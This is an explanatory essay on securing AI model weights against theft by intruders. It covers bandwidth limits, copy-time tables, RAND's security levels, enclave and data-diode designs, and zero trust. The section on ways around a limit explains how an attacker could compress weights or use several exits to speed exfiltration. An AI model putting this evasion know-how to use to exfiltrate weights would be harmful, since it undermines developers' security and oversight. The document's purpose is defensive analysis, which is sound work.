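The management zone needs particular protection. Many servers have a separate processor that lets administrators restart them remotely, update their firmware and change how they start up. This processor works independently of the operating system, so an intruder who reached it might get around the server's security software.

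Encryption could still make the copied file useless. The intruder at CISA reached a system with encrypted files but did not have access to the keys. Weights are harder to protect this way because any cluster that runs the model must be able to decrypt them for its chips to use.

Confidential computing reduces this risk by decrypting data only inside a protected part of the processor, which even the server's administrator should be unable to read. The chips now on sale have gaps in this protection, according to *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from a non-profit task force of engineers and security specialists. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, still depend on the server's main processor for some of it. A simpler measure, which RAND also recommends, is to let researchers use the model only through software that makes the weights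 hard to copy. Neither measure was tested in the earlier cases.

An intruder who found a forgotten copy of the weights could skip several of these steps, since they would not need an administrator's account or any access to the cluster. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that researchers at AI developers sometimes still keep weights on their own hardware and laptops, but that this would probably become less common.

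Finally, the intruders need a way to send the weights out of the network. At MITRE the intruders' hidden machines had their own connection to the internet, and at the Dutch defence ministry the infected firewall connected to the intruders' server. A limit on outgoing traffic set only on the gateway would be of little use, because an intruder who controls the gateway could remove it. The limit has to be on a separate device close to the weights.

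### How long it takes to copy 2 terabytes

The size of the weights helps the defender because large files take longer to copy. A model with a trillion parameters, the numbers it learns in training, takes up 2 terabytes (16 trillion bits) if each parameter occupies two bytes. At 1 gigabit a second, the copy would take about 4.4 hours, so an intruder could finish overnight. At 1 megabit a second, it would take about 185 days.

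| Outgoing rate | Full 2 terabytes | Compressed to a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 5 gigabits a second (the rate implied by the Tianjin seller's claims) | 53 minutes | 13 minutes |
| 1 gigabit a second | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 100 megabits a second | 44 hours | 11 hours |
| 10 megabits a second | 18.5 days | 4.6 days |
| 1 megabit a second | 185 days | 46 days |

These times assume that the intruder uses the whole connection without a break. Sharing it with legitimate users would slow the theft.

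A limit of 1 megabit a second allows about 20,000 words of plain text a second, at six bytes a word. That is plenty for a few hundred researchers who only ask a model questions, but far too little for a public service. A million users who each received ten words a second would need about 480 megabits a second, and at that rate 2 terabytes could leave the network in about nine hours.

A company with a public service can also check that the answers leaving its servers are genuine model output. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes a method in which a second server checks a sample of the model's answers. The sample must be unpredictable to an intruder, who could otherwise hide pieces of the weights in the unchecked answers. The second server needs to send out little more than its verdict, so its outgoing data can be limited more strictly than that of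 the server that answers the public.

#### Anthropic's limits

In May 2025 Anthropic announced limits on how fast data can leave the computing environments where it keeps model weights. It described the limits as preliminary and introduced them with more than 100 other new controls. To set the limits, the company had to learn what data normally left its systems, which also made suspicious transfers easier to detect. It expected the limits eventually to be low enough that an intruder would find it very difficult to copy the weights before someone noticed. It did not publish the limits, so outsiders can't calculate how long a theft would take.

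Anthropic designed its 2025 protections for model weights to stop criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, less privileged insiders and untargeted attacks by state groups, but not state attackers who specifically target the company. They were meant to withstand attacks like the indiscriminate first stage of the FortiGate campaign, but not necessarily the campaign's later attacks on chosen victims. Anthropic thought it might eventually have to move weights to networks with no outside connection.

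#### Ways around a limit

An intruder can compress the weights to upload them faster. Developers often store each parameter in four bits instead of 16 to make a model cheaper to run, usually with some loss of quality. This reduces 2 terabytes to half a terabyte, and the upload time at 1 megabit a second from 185 days to 46. A thief could compress the file further than a developer would, because the thief can wait days for it to unpack. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) considers ways to make weights harder to compress, but rates strict upload limits among the simplest and most effective defences. It also suggests limiting transfers between a system's internal parts.

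A limit on outbound traffic is also weaker when there are several exits. With ten exits, each limited to 1 megabit a second, an intruder could send out a compressed copy of the weights in less than five days. The owner therefore has to limit the combined traffic from the systems that hold the weights and find every exit, including any the intruder has created.

Long stays are the hardest problem, since intruders in Mandiant's espionage cases went unnoticed for a median of 122 days. In that time, a limit of 1 megabit a second would let out about 1.3 terabytes, which is only two-thirds of the full file but more than twice the size of the compressed one. Some intruders with the BRICKSTORM backdoor stayed for nearly 400 days. Making a compressed copy take that long would require a limit of about 0.12 megabits a second. A small team could still exchange text with the model at that rate, but images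 or experimental data would quickly exceed it.

A low bandwidth limit is most useful for giving defenders more time. If researchers normally use a tenth of the limit, a connection that stays full for a week should raise an alarm. An intruder trying to avoid attention would have to use only a small part of the limit, which would slow the theft further. The extra time helps only if someone is monitoring the connection. MITRE took more than 90 days to notice its intruders, long enough to send out a compressed copy of the model about twice at 1 megabit a second.

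### RAND's five security levels

Developers and governments now discuss protecting weights in terms of security levels that come from RAND's 2024 framework. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, listed 38 ways of stealing weights and estimated which attackers could use each one. They then defined five levels, based on which attackers a system could probably stop. Each level includes the measures from the levels below it.

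Thiergart and colleagues have since drafted more detailed requirements for SL5, the highest security level. They imagine an attack by the equivalent of 1,000 skilled people, with a budget of up to $1 billion and several years to work.

| Level | Attackers the system can probably stop | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Second login factor; commercial security software |
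| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers; guarded data centres |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Separate devices for weights; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state groups | Isolated storage; hardware limits on outgoing data |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | No outside network connections, in Thiergart and colleagues' draft |

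RAND offers the measures as a rough guide, not a complete standard. The experts agreed much more about what amateurs and criminals could do than about what leading states could do, so the measures for SL4 and SL5 are less certain than those for the lower levels.

An ordinary research network behind a VPN gateway probably belongs at SL2 if well run, and at SL1 or below if not. This is a judgement, not an official rating. Prompt updates, a second login factor and central control of the weights would stop many opportunistic attackers. But an institute that installs updates late is exposed even to attackers who rely on published exploits.

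Such a network usually falls short of SL3 because the same directory accounts open the gateway, the office machines and the cluster. An intruder who controls the directory can get into all three, so the network lacks two independent layers of security. The intruders at MITRE and the Dutch ministry were state groups of the kind SL4 is meant to stop, so even a well-run research network could be two levels short of what it needs against them. A laboratory can protect its weights at a higher level than its office network, but only if the two do not depend on the same accounts and administrators.

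Laboratories have no common official requirement to measure themselves against. Guo and Tomlinson point out that AI data centres still lack established security standards of their own.

### Two designs for the highest level

Thiergart and colleagues would remove the internet-facing gateway. Their SL5 network has no connection to outside networks, so an intruder scanning the internet would find nothing to attack. Researchers could work from another city, but only in an office built to the same physical standards, so the chemist could not log in from her hotel.

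Encrypted links could connect the offices and data centres. Each link would need at least two encryption devices from different suppliers, one after the other, so that a flaw in one product would not expose the traffic. This addresses a weakness in the earlier cases, where a flaw in a single manufacturer's appliance let intruders in. The draft leaves open whether two devices would be enough against a leading state.

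Inside this network, the weights would be kept in smaller, separate areas called weight enclaves, where only tested and digitally signed code could run. Hardware would limit how fast data could leave each enclave, even if nobody noticed an attempted theft. This limit works only if the model is much larger than the answers and other results that researchers need to take out. The draft does not set a rate, because the right one depends on the size of the model and the expected attacker.

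Staff would have to carry larger transfers on encrypted drives. This could make it impractical to train one model at several sites, since the sites normally exchange large updates throughout training. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge the problem and ask for other solutions.

Traffic still crosses the enclave's boundary in both directions, because researchers send code in and get results out. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes one-way links, called data diodes, for centres that run finished models. A data diode enforces the direction in hardware, for example with an optical cable that has a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other, so no software change can make it carry data the other way.

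Users need to send questions and receive answers, so a centre of this kind needs at least one path in and another out. The diodes make it harder for an intruder to control a machine inside, because no single connection can both deliver commands and return the results. But weights could still leave through the outbound path, so it needs its own limit or check. RAND also divides the centre into strictly separated parts and uses mathematical proofs to verify the rules for communication between them.

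This design gives up a lot of convenience because it depends on fixed software, limited connectivity and restricted physical access. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. RAND believes builders could use proven technology, but it recommends detailed design work and prototypes first because the complete system is still unproven in use.

Comer and Young (2026), a RAND researcher and a security consultant, made similar choices in their presentation *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*. They accepted delays and intermittent service, allowed no software changes or networking, and kept the number of people on site to a minimum. They thought adding controls to a general-purpose data centre had "limited upside". That may be right for a centre that only answers questions, but a research institute needs to change its software and try new experiments. It could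 use such a centre for finished models but not for most of its daily work.

### Replacing the VPN gateway

Per-application access is a less drastic change. The service checks the user's identity and the state of her laptop, then connects her to one program, such as the file server, rather than the whole internal network. Neither she nor a thief who steals her session has a route to the payroll server.

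This approach has some official support. Guo and Tomlinson write that firewalls and VPNs are "often inadequate" against stolen credentials, insiders and supply-chain attacks. They recommend zero trust, which continuously checks every user, device and application, and which Clancy also advised after the break-in at MITRE. However, they do not tell laboratories to remove VPN gateways, and their document is only a draft, on which NIST took comments until 25 September 2026. RAND also includes zero trust in its security levels, which use progressively stricter stages of a CISA model from SL1 to SL4.

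The change would probably have hindered the intruders at MITRE, because a hijacked session would have given them access only to that researcher's programs. They would have needed an administrator's session or another flaw to reach the VMware systems.

Guo and Tomlinson overstate the protection, though, when they write that zero trust prevents an attacker from stealing the model even if one component is compromised. An intruder who compromises the service that confirms users' identities may be able to log in as anyone. JAXA's attacker entered its cloud service with account information stolen from the internal network, and the attacker on the Palo Alto firewalls tried to get the keys for signing login messages. Per-application access makes such accounts and keys even more important.

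The new service also has to accept connections from unknown computers on the internet, so it can have the same kinds of flaw as a VPN gateway. Many institutes would rent it from a cloud provider. The provider could install a fix for all its customers within hours, avoiding the delays that leave so many appliances exposed. But one break-in at the provider could endanger all of them, and an outage could lock out every remote user at once. An institute may be no more able to inspect the provider's systems than it was to inspect its old appliance.

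Scientists usually log in to a research cluster through a shared machine, from which they start computing jobs and open files. A per-application access service may treat that machine as a single application, even though users can reach much of the cluster from it. Replacing the gateway with such a service would then protect the office network from someone with a stolen cluster account, but would do little to protect the weights. The institute would still have to restrict what each account can do inside the cluster.

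### Would an AI laboratory be different?

The earlier cases are an imperfect guide to a theft of weights, because none of the confirmed thefts is known to have involved as much data as a large model's weights. Even the 10,000 files that the intruders at JAXA may have opened could take up much less space.

RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It refers to models from Meta and Mistral. Neither leak is known to have involved a breached gateway.

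A developer could also keep its weights in a separate enclave, so that an attacker who breached the gateway and the office network would not automatically be able to reach them. This protects only the weights that stay inside the enclave. The classified network that holds o3 at Los Alamos is a strict version of this arrangement.

Researchers need to test, adjust and examine a model every day. Thiergart and colleagues propose doing this work inside the enclave but banning interactive coding there, so researchers could not run a few lines of code and immediately see the result. Some would be tempted to keep a copy of the model somewhere more convenient. The separation also fails if the enclave accepts passwords from the office directory.

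AI developers may not use the appliances in these cases. Many rent computers from cloud companies, and staff may reach them without a conventional VPN gateway. Anthropic's list of six main routes of attack includes employees' devices, cloud services and internet-facing servers, but does not mention firewalls or VPN gateways. Developers have good reasons not to publish details of their networks, so outsiders can't tell how many use these appliances. The comparison is therefore stronger for public institutes and university computing centres, which commonly offer remote access through a VPN, than for the largest AI companies.

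JAXA first reported access to a server for general administration, part of an office network that held nothing like a model. But NERVE and the Dutch ministry's network were both for research, so they were closer to a laboratory's working environment than to its payroll system. Neither is known to have held the weights of a leading model.

An intruder confined to the office network could still steal valuable knowledge of how models are built. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), explains that this knowledge is spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories. It is harder to contain than weights and much smaller. At 1 megabit a second, 10 megabytes of code and notes would take 80 seconds to transfer, so a limit that delayed the theft of weights for months would hardly slow the theft of this knowledge.

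Such methods can save a rival a great deal of computing, though a thief who stole only the methods would still have to pay for training. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2023 better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of performance in language models about every eight months. As the main defence, they recommend giving each person and system only part of the knowledge. At the highest levels of protection this could mean restricting researchers' travel and communication, which a laboratory that depends on open collaboration would find very hard to accept.
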